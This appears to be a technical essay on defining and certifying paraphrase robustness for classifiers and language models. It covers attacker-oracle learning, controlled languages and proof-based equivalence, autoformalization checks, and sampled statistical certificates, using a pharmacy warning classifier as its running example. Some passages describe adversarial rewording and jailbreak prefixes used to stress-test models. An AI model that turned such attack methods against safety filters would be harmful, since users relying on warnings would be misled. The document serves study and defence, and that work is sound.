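How long this takes depends on the Littlestone dimension of the family of classifiers the algorithm can choose from. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that the best possible learner can be forced to make, if it learns the correct answer after each mistake and some member of the family is always right. Suppose the family contains 1,024 rules of the form "warn if the dose is above t", each with a different t. A learner that always follows the middle rule among those still possible makes at most ten mistakes, because each mistake eliminates about half of the remaining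 rules.

Montasser and colleagues prove that a family is learnable through queries to an attacker, for every possible perturbation set, exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. This condition is stricter than the one for a learner that has a full description of the set. If t can be any real number, the dimension is infinite, so queries aren't enough, but a learner that knows S(x) can still succeed. They conclude that knowledge of the set shouldn't be taken for granted.

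The attacker needs a definition of S(x), even though the algorithm does not. Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that programming a perfect attacker requires specifying the set inside it, and that such an attacker is generally impractical even for simple sets. Its confirmation that there are no mistakes is in effect a certificate. The algorithm also gives z the label of x without checking it. If the attacker returned the question about water as a variant of the question about wine, the classifier would learn to warn people about water.

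Montasser and colleagues also consider imperfect attackers, which may miss some of a classifier's mistakes. If some classifier in the family resists such an attacker completely, training with the attacker guarantees that its future attacks will rarely succeed. A stronger attacker may still succeed often. If the pharmacy trained its classifier against a program that swaps synonyms, the guarantee wouldn't cover customers who use slang.

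Their third model comes closest to needing no definition. The system is already in use, real attackers send it altered texts, and the learner finds out the correct label after each successful attack. Again assuming that some classifier in the family is always right, the total number of successful attacks is at most the family's Littlestone dimension, whatever S(x) is.

For a large network, this limit may be too high to be useful. The dimension of a finite family is at most log₂ of the number of classifiers in it. BERT's 110 million parameters, stored at 32 bits each, take up 3.52 billion bits, so a network of that size has a limit of about 3.5 billion successful attacks by this calculation. The true dimension may be much lower, but it is hard to calculate.

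The third model also needs someone to notice each failure and supply the correct label. That person does the oracle's job one text at a time, which is much easier than writing a rule for every text in advance. But the pharmacy gets a limit on the number of failures instead of a proof that there are none, and each failure could leave a customer without a warning about alcohol.

### How much of the dilemma survives

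The dilemma is most convincing when the specification must preserve the label and be exactly right for every text. Given one example of each label, a perfect test of whether two texts have the same label is also a perfect classifier, and the only reason to keep the network would be that it needs less computation. Querying a perfect attacker doesn't avoid this problem, because the attacker needs the same test.

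The argument is weaker for meaning preservation. A pharmacy with a perfect test of whether two texts mean the same thing would still have most of its work to do, because the test would not include information about which drugs are dangerous with alcohol. The obstacles are that nobody has such a test and that people disagree about what results it should give.

Neither version rules out a useful guarantee over a smaller set. But the dilemma affects how engineers can build such a set, because a correct classifier can't get the certificate if even one member is invalid. A learned checker with a low error rate isn't good enough for a set of thousands of texts, as the 79% figure shows. The engineers need a reason to believe that every member is valid, and it has to come from how they construct the set. A pharmacist could approve each template and every word that may fill its gaps. Alternatively,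 if the language is simple enough to allow a parser that never misreads a sentence, that parser could replace the oracle.

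## Restricted languages and logical forms where equivalence can be decided

A controlled natural language is a part of a language restricted so that each sentence has one fixed formal reading. Nobody can write a parser that interprets all English correctly, but such a parser is possible for a sufficiently restricted part of English. The parser turns each sentence into a formula, and a program can then try to prove that two formulas are equivalent. A proof can settle whether two texts in the restricted language say the same thing, but the restriction excludes most of what people write.

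### Sentences with one fixed reading

Researchers at the University of Zurich have developed Attempto Controlled English since the 1990s. It looks like ordinary English but has a limited grammar and fixed rules that resolve ambiguity. For example, a phrase that begins with "with" always describes the verb, so "A customer swallows a tablet with a coating" describes how the customer swallows. To describe the tablet, a writer has to use "a tablet that has a coating". A reader who doesn't know the rule will misunderstand the first version, although the parser interprets it as its designers intended.

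Many controlled languages are less strict. Tobias Kuhn's 2014 survey covers 100 based on English, including some for technical manuals that only aim to make text clearer for people or easier to translate. Sentences in these languages are simpler than ordinary English, but they aren't assigned logical formulas.

Where formulas do exist, they define a perturbation set. Let L be the controlled language, F(x) the formula for the sentence x, and T a list of background facts. Then

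S(x) = { x' in L : F(x') follows from T and F(x), and F(x) follows from T and F(x') }.

This is mutual entailment again, but a proof replaces the language model's judgement, and the engineers write down which background knowledge counts.

### A proof in both directions

Consider "Every patient is registered" and "No patient is unregistered". Let P(x) mean that x is a patient and R(x) that x is registered. The two formulas are

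∀x (P(x) → R(x)), or "for every x, if x is a patient, then x is registered", and

¬∃x (P(x) ∧ ¬R(x)), or "there is no x that is a patient and is not registered".

Each follows from the other:

1. Assume the first formula, and suppose that the second is false. Then someone, a, is a patient and isn't registered. But the first formula implies that a is registered, which is a contradiction, so the second formula must be true.
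2. Assume the second formula, and let a be any patient. If a weren't registered, a would be exactly what the second formula rules out. So a is registered, and since a could be any patient, the first formula is true.

A program called a solver can also check whether two formulas are equivalent by searching for a situation in which one is true and the other false. If it proves that no such situation exists, the formulas are equivalent.

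The proof depends on reading "unregistered" as "not registered". If a parser treated it as a new property U, neither formula would entail the other unless ∀x (U(x) ↔ ¬R(x)) were added to T. Both formulas are also true of a clinic with no patients, although an inspector who reads "Every patient is registered" would probably assume that the clinic has some.

### How much grammar a program can handle

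A program can always determine whether two formulas are equivalent in propositional logic, which combines whole statements with "and", "or" and "not". With n basic statements there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false, and the program can check them all. Full first-order logic adds "every" and "some" along with relations between things. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proved in 1936 that it is undecidable, which means that no program can determine equivalence for every pair of formulas. A program that searches for a proof of equivalence will eventually find one if one exists, but otherwise the search may never end.

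The two-variable fragment of first-order logic is decidable. Its formulas use only the variables x and y, but can reuse them. "Every patient takes a tablet that has a coating" can be written with two variables, because once the patient has been linked to the tablet, the patient's variable can be reused for the coating. "Some patient saw a doctor who knew a nurse who had treated that patient" needs a third variable, because the nurse is linked to both the doctor and the patient.

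In 2004, the logician Ian Pratt-Hartmann worked out how hard such reasoning is for several fragments of English, which he built up by adding one construction after another:

| What the fragment contains | Example | Deciding what follows from what |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns with "every", "some", "no" and "is" | No nurse is a patient. | Fast |
| Also relative clauses | Every nurse who is not a patient is a donor. | Decidable, but no fast method is known |
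| Also verbs with an object | Every nurse who knows a patient trusts some doctor. | Decidable, but can take exponential time |
| Also pronouns that must refer to the closest noun in the grammatical structure | Every nurse who knows a patient trusts every doctor who treats her. ("Her" is the nurse.) | Decidable, but harder still |
| Also pronouns that may refer to other nouns | The same sentence, where "her" is the patient | Undecidable |

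The last two rows differ only in what a pronoun may refer to. If "her" refers to the nurse, the formula needs only two variables. If it refers to the patient, the formula has to relate a nurse, a patient and a doctor. Undecidability applies to the fragment as a whole, so a solver may still settle many of its sentences quickly.

### Why logical equivalence is not sameness of meaning

Even in a decidable fragment, the program decides logical equivalence, which isn't quite the relation the specification requires. *The Problem of Logical-Form Equivalence* (Shieber, 1993) explains the difference for software that turns formulas into sentences. In such software, a reasoner chooses the content and passes it as a formula to a generator, which looks for a sentence with that meaning. The grammar pairs each reading of a sentence with one formula, its canonical form. The generator therefore has to recognise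 every other formula with the same meaning, or the reasoner would have to use the grammar to produce the canonical form itself.

Logical equivalence covers some of these cases. "John threw a large red ball" and "John threw a red ball that is large" produce the same conditions in a different order, and the order makes no logical difference. In other cases, logical equivalence is too strict. The formulas for "Clapton led Derek and the Dominos" and "Clapton was the leader of Derek and the Dominos" aren't logically equivalent, because logic alone doesn't connect "led" with "leader". Someone has to add that connection to T.

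Logical equivalence is also too coarse. Adding "and either it is raining or it is not raining" to the sentence about Clapton produces an equivalent formula, but Shieber points out that the two sentences differ in meaning. Given T, its theorems also entail each other, as they do under strict entailment. If T contains the axioms of geometry, a program that checks whether a student has stated Pythagoras's theorem could therefore never get a certificate, because to get one it would have to give every other theorem the same mark.

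The pharmacy's classifier would be less affected, since a remark about rain doesn't change which medicines are dangerous with wine. But if the controlled language allows sentences of any length, a writer can add any number of such remarks, so S(x) is infinite and nobody can test every member.

Other researchers had claimed to solve Shieber's problem by choosing a weaker kind of equivalence, such as one that treats formulas as equivalent only if they differ at most in the order of their conditions. A formula with ten conditions can still be written in 3,628,800 orders. Shieber's main objection was that the same strategy, taken to its limit, would count formulas as equivalent only if they are identical. That test is trivial to compute, but it leaves the reasoner to find the canonical form by itself.

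A real solution would need a formal language that makes exactly the distinctions in meaning that affect how people phrase sentences. Shieber considered this a philosophical problem rather than a technical one and was agnostic about whether anyone would solve it. In a footnote, he mentioned a possibility raised by the linguist Zellig Harris, that sentences themselves are the only suitable language for representing their meanings.

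### Declared rewrite rules

Another approach is to list the permitted changes individually. Shieber's own system, GENESYS, used rules that rewrote one formula as another. Some rules applied laws of logic, for example to reorder conditions, and others relied on facts, such as the link between "led" and "leader". The rules gave the system's designers very fine control over what counted as equivalent, but Shieber called the method ad hoc and regarded it as a stopgap.

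A robustness guarantee can tolerate an ad hoc list, provided that every rule on it is right. In 2020, Yuhao Zhang, Aws Albarghouthi and Loris D'Antoni proposed a small language for declaring such rules on strings of text. Each rule has a pattern to look for and a set of replacements, and the specification limits how many times each rule may apply. The pharmacy could declare, for example:

- Replace "painkillers" with "analgesics", at most once.
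- Replace "Is it safe to" at the start of a question with "Is it OK to", at most once.
- Delete "please", at most twice.

S(x) then contains everything the rules can produce from x within these limits. It excludes the remark about rain because no rule adds one. It is also much smaller than a set that allows unlimited replacements. Of the 15,625 versions of the earlier example sentence, only 265 change at most two words.

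Because of the limits, S(x) excludes a text four replacements away from x, even if two permitted steps of two replacements each lead to it. A similarity threshold can also exclude a text reached in two permitted steps, but that text may no longer mean the same as x. If every rule preserves meaning exactly, the text four replacements away still means the same as x, and the only error is that S(x) omits some equivalent texts.

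A person still has to decide whether each rule preserves meaning, and the answer can vary from sentence to sentence, as the earlier question "Is an analgesic a painkiller?" shows. The pharmacist can add a condition to a rule, but only for exceptions they think of.

### From free text to a formula

Customers don't write in a controlled language, so someone has to translate their messages into formulas. Programs that do this are called semantic parsers. They can turn a question about geography, for instance, into a query that a database can answer. Huang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers*, define the meaning-preserving changes to a question x with the correct formula y as

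S(x, y) = { x' in B(x) : o(x') = y },

where B(x) is a set of allowed changes and o is "an ideal parser" that gives every question its correct formula. (Their set pairs each x' with y.) The definition is precise, but o is an oracle. Anyone who had it could use it in place of the parser under test, as in the dilemma of the previous section.

In their experiments, crowd workers took the place of o. Three people compared each altered question with the original, and Huang and colleagues kept it if at least two said the meaning was the same. This removed 17% of the questions with replaced content words, 18% of those machine-translated into another language and back, and 39% of those with reordered words. Three parsers answered 90% to 94% of the original geography questions correctly, but only 30% to 49% of the reordered ones. Current language models are far more capable than these parsers, but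 the results show that real parsers can be very far from the ideal one.

More general definitions have the same gap. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala et al.) reviews 81 papers on automatically translating informal language into formal languages. It defines a formalisation as a formal expression that is equivalent to the original text according to a criterion E. It leaves E undefined and adds a second criterion, V, which is a computable approximation of E. A prover can compare two formulas, but neither it nor the definition connects a formula to the English sentence it came from.

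### Comparing formalisations by proof

If a language model writes the formulas, one can ask for two and let a solver compare them. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, do this without needing a correct formula to compare against:

1. A model translates a rule into a formula.
2. It translates the formula back into English, without seeing the original rule.
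3. It translates this new English text into a second formula.
4. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

The test covered 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Before any repairs, between 44.7% and 66.2% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the body of law. The solver finished every comparison in less than a second, so the difficulty with these rules was the translation, not the logic.

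Amrollahi and colleagues stress that a pass also doesn't guarantee that the meaning was preserved. Suppose a leaflet says "Take no more than four tablets a day", and the model writes n < 4 instead of n ≤ 4. It may then translate this correctly as "Take fewer than four tablets a day" and turn that back into n < 4. The formulas agree, but both are wrong. To look for such cases, the researchers had a separate model judge whether the original rule and its back-translation entailed each other. After repairs, some rules that passed the solver's check showed signs of a changed meaning, but these signs were 1.4 to 2.5 times as common among rules that failed.

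Checking a translation against a correct formula is a harder test. *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* (Danso, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on translating English sentences into linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to propositional logic. On average, only about half of the formulas were grammatical, and 24.4% were equivalent to the correct one. When the models wrote the formulas as Python code, the best reached just over 61% equivalence. The newest of the seven, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is at least a generation old, so current models may do better.

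Danso and colleagues also gave the models a fixed list of basic statements, because formulas built from different statements can't be meaningfully compared. Without such a list, someone has to match the variables. Gupte and Ramesh (2025) did this by hand for two requirements at General Motors in *Towards Autoformalization of LLM-Generated Outputs for Requirement Verification*. In one, a chime starts if the average speed is at or above a set value or the seatbelt is inactive. In the other, it starts if the mean speed is greater than that value or the seatbelt isn't plugged in.

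They report that a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, confirmed that the two requirements are equivalent. As written, they aren't, because the first requires a chime when the car is travelling at exactly the set speed with the seatbelt plugged in, and the second doesn't. The proof may be correct, but the formalisation or the matching must have removed the difference between "at or above" and "greater than".

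Gupte and Ramesh treat a failed proof as a sign that two requirements differ, but it may only mean that the prover missed a proof that exists. This matters especially in mathematics, where the formal languages are so expressive that equivalence is undecidable. *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* presents BEq, an automated test for comparing formal mathematical statements, but no such test can always give the right answer.

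### Amazon's automated reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services sells a system that applies this kind of comparison to chatbots. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how the system checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues posted a version in November 2025.) A language model first translates the policy into a set of formal rules, M. Three language models then each translate the question and answer into a premise P and a conclusion C. By default, the system continues only if all three translations support the claim that P implies C. It approves the answer as "valid" if C follows from M and P.

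The researchers tested the system on 563 questions and answers, three times each, with policies that no person had checked:

| Agreement required | Valid answers approved | Approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None (one translation) | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| Two of three translations | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| All three translations | 14.9% | 5.6% |

An and colleagues emphasise a different figure, a "soundness" of 99.4% with all three translations. This is 100% minus the 10 wrong approvals as a share of all 1,689 decisions, including the many in which the system approved nothing. A system that never approved anything would score 100%, and the researchers acknowledge that abstaining raises the score. About one in eighteen of the answers the system approved was wrong.

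Three translators can agree on a reading that the policy's author didn't intend. In the researchers' example, a park charges a senior visitor a fee of $38.125 if she pays partly with credits, which she can buy at a discount. A chatbot says that $35.40 isn't enough to get in. The solver finds a counterexample, which two language models had missed, in which the visitor buys $15 of credits for $9, so that she spends $32.125 before tax and $35.34 with it. But the policy applies a 10% tax to "the final expense", and the counterexample holds only if this means the amount the visitor spends. If it means the fee before credits, the same visit costs $35.94, and the chatbot was right. The formal rules contain one of these readings before the three translators begin, so their agreement can't reveal the ambiguity.

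When experts revised the formal version of an airline's refund policy, the share of valid answers that the system approved rose from 25% to 45.5%, and its wrong approvals fell from two to none. The test had only 62 cases, and the experts had used about two-thirds of them while revising. They needed several hours for this one policy, partly because they had to settle questions the document left open, such as whether a passenger who flew after a five-hour delay can still claim a refund.

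The system's logic leaves out "every" and "some" on the grounds that policies rarely need them in complicated ways. This makes the solver's work easier, but some questions are still undecidable because the rules can multiply unknown whole numbers, and no algorithm can solve all such equations.

### Who can accept the restriction

Restricted languages are best suited to engineering requirements. A few trained people write them, many others rely on them for years, and the difference between "at or above" and "greater than" matters enough to argue over. Writers can learn a controlled language or fill in templates, although *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) notes that templates are more reliable but can express less. Writers also have to state what they would normally leave out. *Learning-Infused Formal Reasoning* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2026) points out that requirements often contain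 hidden assumptions and depend on the conventions of a field.

If the requirements stay in free text, a person needs to check the translation. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a method for proving properties of programs with the help of language models. It calls the method "formal program reasoning" rather than end-to-end verification because nobody has formally verified all the translations involved.

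Policies are suitable for formalization if someone owns them and has time to check the formulas. Rules about who may access which files in a cloud system are already formal, so a program can compare two versions exactly, but administrators misread them. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, built a tool that describes in readable form which requests a policy allows. It shows a language model's simplified description only if that description is accurate enough, judged by counting the matching requests, and otherwise shows the formal one. With the tool, people's accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change rose from 39% to 93%. For a refund policy in ordinary prose, the hours of checking are worthwhile only if the company uses the result for many conversations.

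Equivalence is decidable for simple database queries that select and combine records, but not for query languages as a whole. A database's fixed list of tables and columns largely removes the problem of matching variables. Users still ask their questions in free text, but the system can restate its query in controlled English and ask whether that is what they meant. This check works for an analyst who knows the data and can recognise a wrong interpretation.

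The pharmacy could write its rules about alcohol in a controlled language and use a solver to find duplicates and contradictions. It could also certify its classifier for every question up to a certain length that the restricted grammar can produce with an equivalent formula. But "Am I OK having one vino while on my pain pills?" is outside that grammar, so the assistant would have to ask the customer to rephrase it or pass it to an uncertified part of the system.

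## Guarantees over sampled paraphrases instead of the worst case

A question that no grammar or word list covers can still come under a statistical guarantee. The pharmacy's engineers can collect many rewordings of the question about painkillers and wine, run the classifier on them and count how often its answer changes. For this they need a distribution D, a source that produces each rewording with some fixed probability. If x' is drawn from D, the guarantee is

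P( f(x') = f(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the highest failure rate the pharmacy will accept. D takes the place of the perturbation set S(x). Sampling requires only a way to draw from D and run the system, so the engineers can test a language model that is too large for current verifiers, even if all they can do is send it text and read its replies.

### What 300 samples can show

Suppose the engineers draw 300 rewordings independently, and the classifier outputs "warn" for all of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1% this is 4.9%, and at higher rates it is lower still. The chance is exactly 5% at

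p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%,

which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. "95%" describes the procedure. If the engineers repeated it many times, the true rate would exceed the bound at most one time in twenty.

If n sampled paraphrases produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 samples without a failure. A single failure in 300 samples raises the bound from about 1% to about 1.6%.

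Each bound covers rewordings of one question. If the pharmacy tests 1,000 questions, as many as 50 of the bounds could be wrong on average. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, it would need nearly 1,000 clean samples per question. It could instead let D produce both the question and the rewording, and get one bound for the whole classifier from 300 samples. But an overall failure rate of 1% could mean that the classifier fails on almost every rewording of one question in a hundred.

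A test that finds no failures also doesn't rule them out. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, the engineers have a 22% chance of seeing no failures in 300 samples. Someone who draws 1,000 rewordings has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one failure, and 139 draws give a slightly better than 50% chance. A directed search like SECA, which keeps the most damaging rewordings, may need far fewer.

### Robustness to most changes

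Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) built this weaker requirement into training in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*. Under the worst-case definition, a classifier fails on an image if any permitted change gives it the wrong label. Under theirs, it fails only if

P( f(x') ≠ y ) > ρ,

where x' is a randomly altered version of the image, y is the correct label and ρ is a small tolerance, such as 1%. Their training method draws random changes to each image and concentrates on those that the classifier handles worst.

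They argue that worst-case training gives up a lot of accuracy to guard against a few rare changes. In a simplified problem with two bell-shaped classes in d dimensions, they prove that the loss in accuracy shrinks in proportion to 1/√d if a fixed share ρ of failures is tolerated, but doesn't shrink if none are. When d is large, a random change rarely points in the one direction that would push an image across the class boundary.

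The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with pixel changes of up to 8/255 of the full range.

| Training | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under at least 99% of random changes | Correct under directed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Against worst-case changes | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Against most changes | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

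The third classifier is the best of the three against random changes and the worst against an attacker. Almost every image has a harmful change nearby, but random sampling rarely finds it.

The method assumes that someone has chosen the distribution and that the changes preserve the correct label. Robey and colleagues used a uniform distribution over a ball of pixel changes, a natural choice because a ball has a volume. Paraphrases have no default distribution. If a question has infinitely many rewordings, they can't all be equally likely, so someone has to decide which are more likely. The geometric argument doesn't apply to text either, since a rewording isn't a small step in a random direction.

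### Certificates for language models

*QuaCer-C* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) proposes statistical certificates for how well language models use knowledge. A related paper, *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), argues that checking every input is futile because a few prompts will always produce a biased reply, so it estimates how likely bias is for a random prompt. It also rejects randomised smoothing, which averages a model's outputs over many altered inputs, because the guarantee applies to the averaged model, not the one people use.

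The published version, *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025), works as follows:

1. The user chooses a set of prompts that are identical except for the demographic group they mention.
2. A program draws a random prefix and puts it in front of every prompt in the set. The prefix may be a string of random tokens or a variation on known jailbreaks, which are texts that get round a model's safety training.
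3. The model answers all the prompts, and a detector decides whether the answers show bias.
4. After n independent repetitions, the Clopper–Pearson method converts the number of unbiased results into a lower and an upper limit on their true rate.

The Clopper–Pearson method, published in 1934, extends the calculation above to any number of failures. It gives both a lower and an upper limit, so its upper limit on the failure rate after 300 clean samples is slightly looser, about 1.2%.

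The certificate depends on the user's choice of distribution and detector, and on the samples being independent. The researchers also have to exclude prompts for which the demographic group should affect the answer, such as a request for advice on becoming a parent. Excluding these prompts takes the same kind of judgement as deciding which rewordings preserve meaning. The researchers describe their certificates as covering average behaviour, because the sampled prefixes may not be the worst ones.

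In later work, a program writes the questions. *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026) generates prompts from knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things. It adds distracting text and synonyms, and reports that this ordinary noise exposes weaknesses in current models. *Lumos* (2025), a system for writing such specifications, includes an example close to the pharmacy's problem. A program picks a drug from a medical knowledge graph, along with one disease it treats and another for which it is unsafe, then asks the model "Which drug treats … and is contraindicated for …?" with four options. The certificate uses 1,000 samples at 95% confidence, enough to estimate the success rate to within about three percentage points.

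The correct answer comes from the graph, so nobody has to label the questions. But every question in this example uses the same template, so the certificate covers variation in the facts and hardly any in the wording.

### How consistent models are under sampled paraphrase

Most studies of sampled paraphrases report averages without a formal guarantee. The largest recent one, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025), tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each of 52,935 questions. Each model always gave its most probable answer, so its answers did not vary randomly.

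An average model gave more than one answer across the six wordings on 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. This share can exceed the failure rate δ, because a question counts if even one of its five paraphrases changes the answer. If 15% of questions count, between 3% and 15% of individual paraphrases changed the answer. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models did worse on paraphrases than on the original wording. The ranking of the models barely changed, with a correlation above 0.9 on every benchmark. The best models in the study date from 2024, so current ones may be more consistent.

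Accuracy and consistency were positively correlated among models with more than 15 billion parameters (0.79) but negatively correlated among smaller models (−0.51). Some weak models satisfied f(x') = f(x) by choosing the same wrong answer whatever the wording.

Lunardi and colleagues offer only indirect evidence that the paraphrases preserve meaning. The number of different answers grew steadily as they added paraphrases, and they take this as a sign of quality. But adding a paraphrase can never reduce that number, so bad paraphrases would have produced the same pattern. They also found equal average accuracy on the first and fifth paraphrases, which shows only that neither was worse than the other. They plan manual checks and paraphrases written by users.

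Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to paraphrase questions, so that each had three wordings. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered each wording with the options in eight different orders. Choi kept a question if the model was right in all eight orders for one or two of the wordings but not for all three. This left 10,274 of 31,610 questions, about a third.

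Choi measures the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three wordings of each question. The consistency score is −log₂ of the average deviation, so higher is better. On general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.19, or an average deviation of 0.22. A model would have roughly that deviation if it answered correctly in every order for two wordings and in half the orders for the third. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score, 3.43, or an average deviation of 0.09.

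Choi selected questions on which one model was inconsistent, so these numbers can't be read as failure rates for ordinary questions. The selection also puts that model at a disadvantage in the comparison. Claude may have had an advantage because it wrote a third of the wordings.

Choi then trained three small models to restate each question and check that their answer stayed the same. This raised the consistency score in five of six comparisons. Llama's consistency score on mathematics rose from 1.92 to 2.32, but its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%. The exception was Mistral 7B on mathematics, which became more accurate but less consistent.

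Many studies now routinely include a paraphrase check. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen et al., October 2026) asked models whether they would first attend to a person or animal in little danger or to an object about to be damaged. To find out whether the results depended on wording, the researchers had one language model rewrite all 285 prompts. Two other models judged each rewrite for equivalence, preserved constraints, natural English and a real change in wording. The researchers dropped every rewrite that failed any test with either judge, leaving 262. They read 50 of these themselves and found no changes in meaning.

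If those 50 were chosen at random, we can be 95% confident that at most 13 of the 262 rewrites are bad. This is reasonable care for the purpose, and more than the two benchmark studies report.

Four models then answered the rewrites. The share of answers that put the person or animal first fell from 14.7% to 11.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and from 78.6% to 73.0% for Jev 1.13, a model that only chooses between options. The confidence intervals for the change included zero for all four models. Jev's ran from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 10, so the test could have missed a large effect. The intervals are wide partly because the 262 prompts are variations on only 34 scenes, and Li and colleagues rightly treated the scenes, not the prompts, as independent.

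An unchanged average doesn't show that individual answers stayed the same, since changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Li and colleagues claim only that their findings hold for the rewrites they tested.

A model that picks its words at random can give different answers to the same question. *Towards a Probabilistic Framework for Analyzing and Improving LLM-Enabled Software* (Baldonado, Bonomo-Braberman and Braberman, 2025) reports running a system 30 times on each of 62 descriptions of programs. For 10 of them, the largest group of equivalent outputs made up less than half of the runs. A study of paraphrases that samples its answers therefore has to measure how often they change when the question stays the same.

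### Whose rewordings count

D can describe what customers write, what a generator writes or what an attacker would choose, and the failure rate can differ greatly among them. For example, the pharmacy's classifier might fail on 0.1% of rewordings in standard English and 20% of those in slang.

| Who writes the rewordings | Share in slang | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A paraphrase generator | 1% | 0.3% |
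| Customers | 15% | 3.1% |
| An attacker who has noticed the weakness | 100% | 20% |

A certificate with δ = 1% would be correct for paraphrases drawn from the generator, even though customers would see a failure rate of 3%. An attacker who finds one rewording that causes a failure can send it every time, which raises the failure rate to 100%.

A bound for the generator implies one for customers if the two distributions are close enough. If no rewording is more than M times as likely to come from a customer as from the generator, the customers' failure rate is at most M times the generator's. But M is hard to estimate, and it is very large if customers regularly use wordings that the generator almost never produces, such as the question about vino.

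The sampling method also matters. Lunardi and colleagues asked for five different paraphrases in a single request. That gives more variety, but the five aren't independent draws, so the formula for 300 samples wouldn't apply to a collection made this way. To use the formula, the engineers would have to request each paraphrase separately.

### What invalid samples do to the estimate

Some of the samples will not preserve the meaning. Let b be the share of invalid samples, r the failure rate on valid ones, and a the share of invalid samples on which the classifier's answer changes. The measured failure rate is then on average

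(1 − b) · r + b · a.

If r is 1%, b is 2% and a is 80%, the measured rate is about 2.6%. More than half of the apparent failures then come from bad paraphrases.

Invalid samples can also make the measured failure rate too low, if the classifier rarely changes its answer on them. But this effect is small, because r can't exceed the measured rate divided by 1 − b. With 2% invalid samples, an upper bound of 1% becomes 1.02%.

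Sampling tolerates bad paraphrases much better than a worst-case proof, which a single bad text can make impossible for a correct classifier. A few bad samples among 300 make the estimate only slightly too high or too low, and the engineers can remove them. At the 24 seconds per judgement that the PAWS annotators needed, one person could check all 300 in two hours.

Invalid samples matter more when a study counts any change in the answer across several paraphrases. If 3% of the paraphrases in a set like that of Lunardi and colleagues were invalid, and the errors were independent, 14% of the questions would have at least one invalid paraphrase, nearly as high as the lower of the two inconsistency rates they report. Many such errors wouldn't affect which of four options is right, so they probably explain only part of the result, but we can't tell how much without a manual check.

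Strict filtering introduces a different bias. Judges probably reject unusual wordings more often than plain ones, and a model may be more likely to fail on the unusual ones. Li and colleagues discarded 8% of their rewrites, so their results apply only to the rest.

### Testing or security

One objection is that all of this is testing, which can't provide security. An attacker doesn't draw from D, and a failure rate of 0.5% won't stop someone who can try 1,000 rewordings. Robey and colleagues' classifier withstood 99% of random changes on most images but was almost always wrong under attack. Sampling from known jailbreaks, as the bias certificates do, makes the test harder but doesn't cover an attacker who looks for new ones.

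This objection is decisive for a filter meant to stop poisoners. But most customers who ask about wine write one message in their own words and are not trying to defeat the assistant. The pharmacy needs to know how many of them will get the wrong answer. If 10,000 customers a month ask about alcohol and the failure rate is below 1%, the pharmacy can expect fewer than 100 wrong answers a month. A worst-case proof over synonym swaps doesn't provide this figure.

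For such users, the pharmacy may not need paraphrases. It can have a pharmacist mark which of 300 random messages from its records call for a warning. The same calculation then bounds the share of messages the classifier gets wrong, and nobody has to decide whether two messages mean the same thing. The bound applies only as long as new messages resemble the old ones, so the pharmacy would have to repeat the test when it sells new medicines or attracts different customers.

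Whether 1% is low enough depends on how much harm a failure could do. If a missed warning can put someone in hospital, the pharmacy may want a rate below one in 10,000. Showing that takes about 30,000 samples with no failures. A computer can run that many quickly, but one person would need 200 hours to check them.

Ordinary customers can also behave a little like attackers. Someone who wants to hear that a glass of wine is fine may rephrase the question after each warning. At a failure rate of 0.5%, five independent attempts have about a 2.5% chance of producing that answer.
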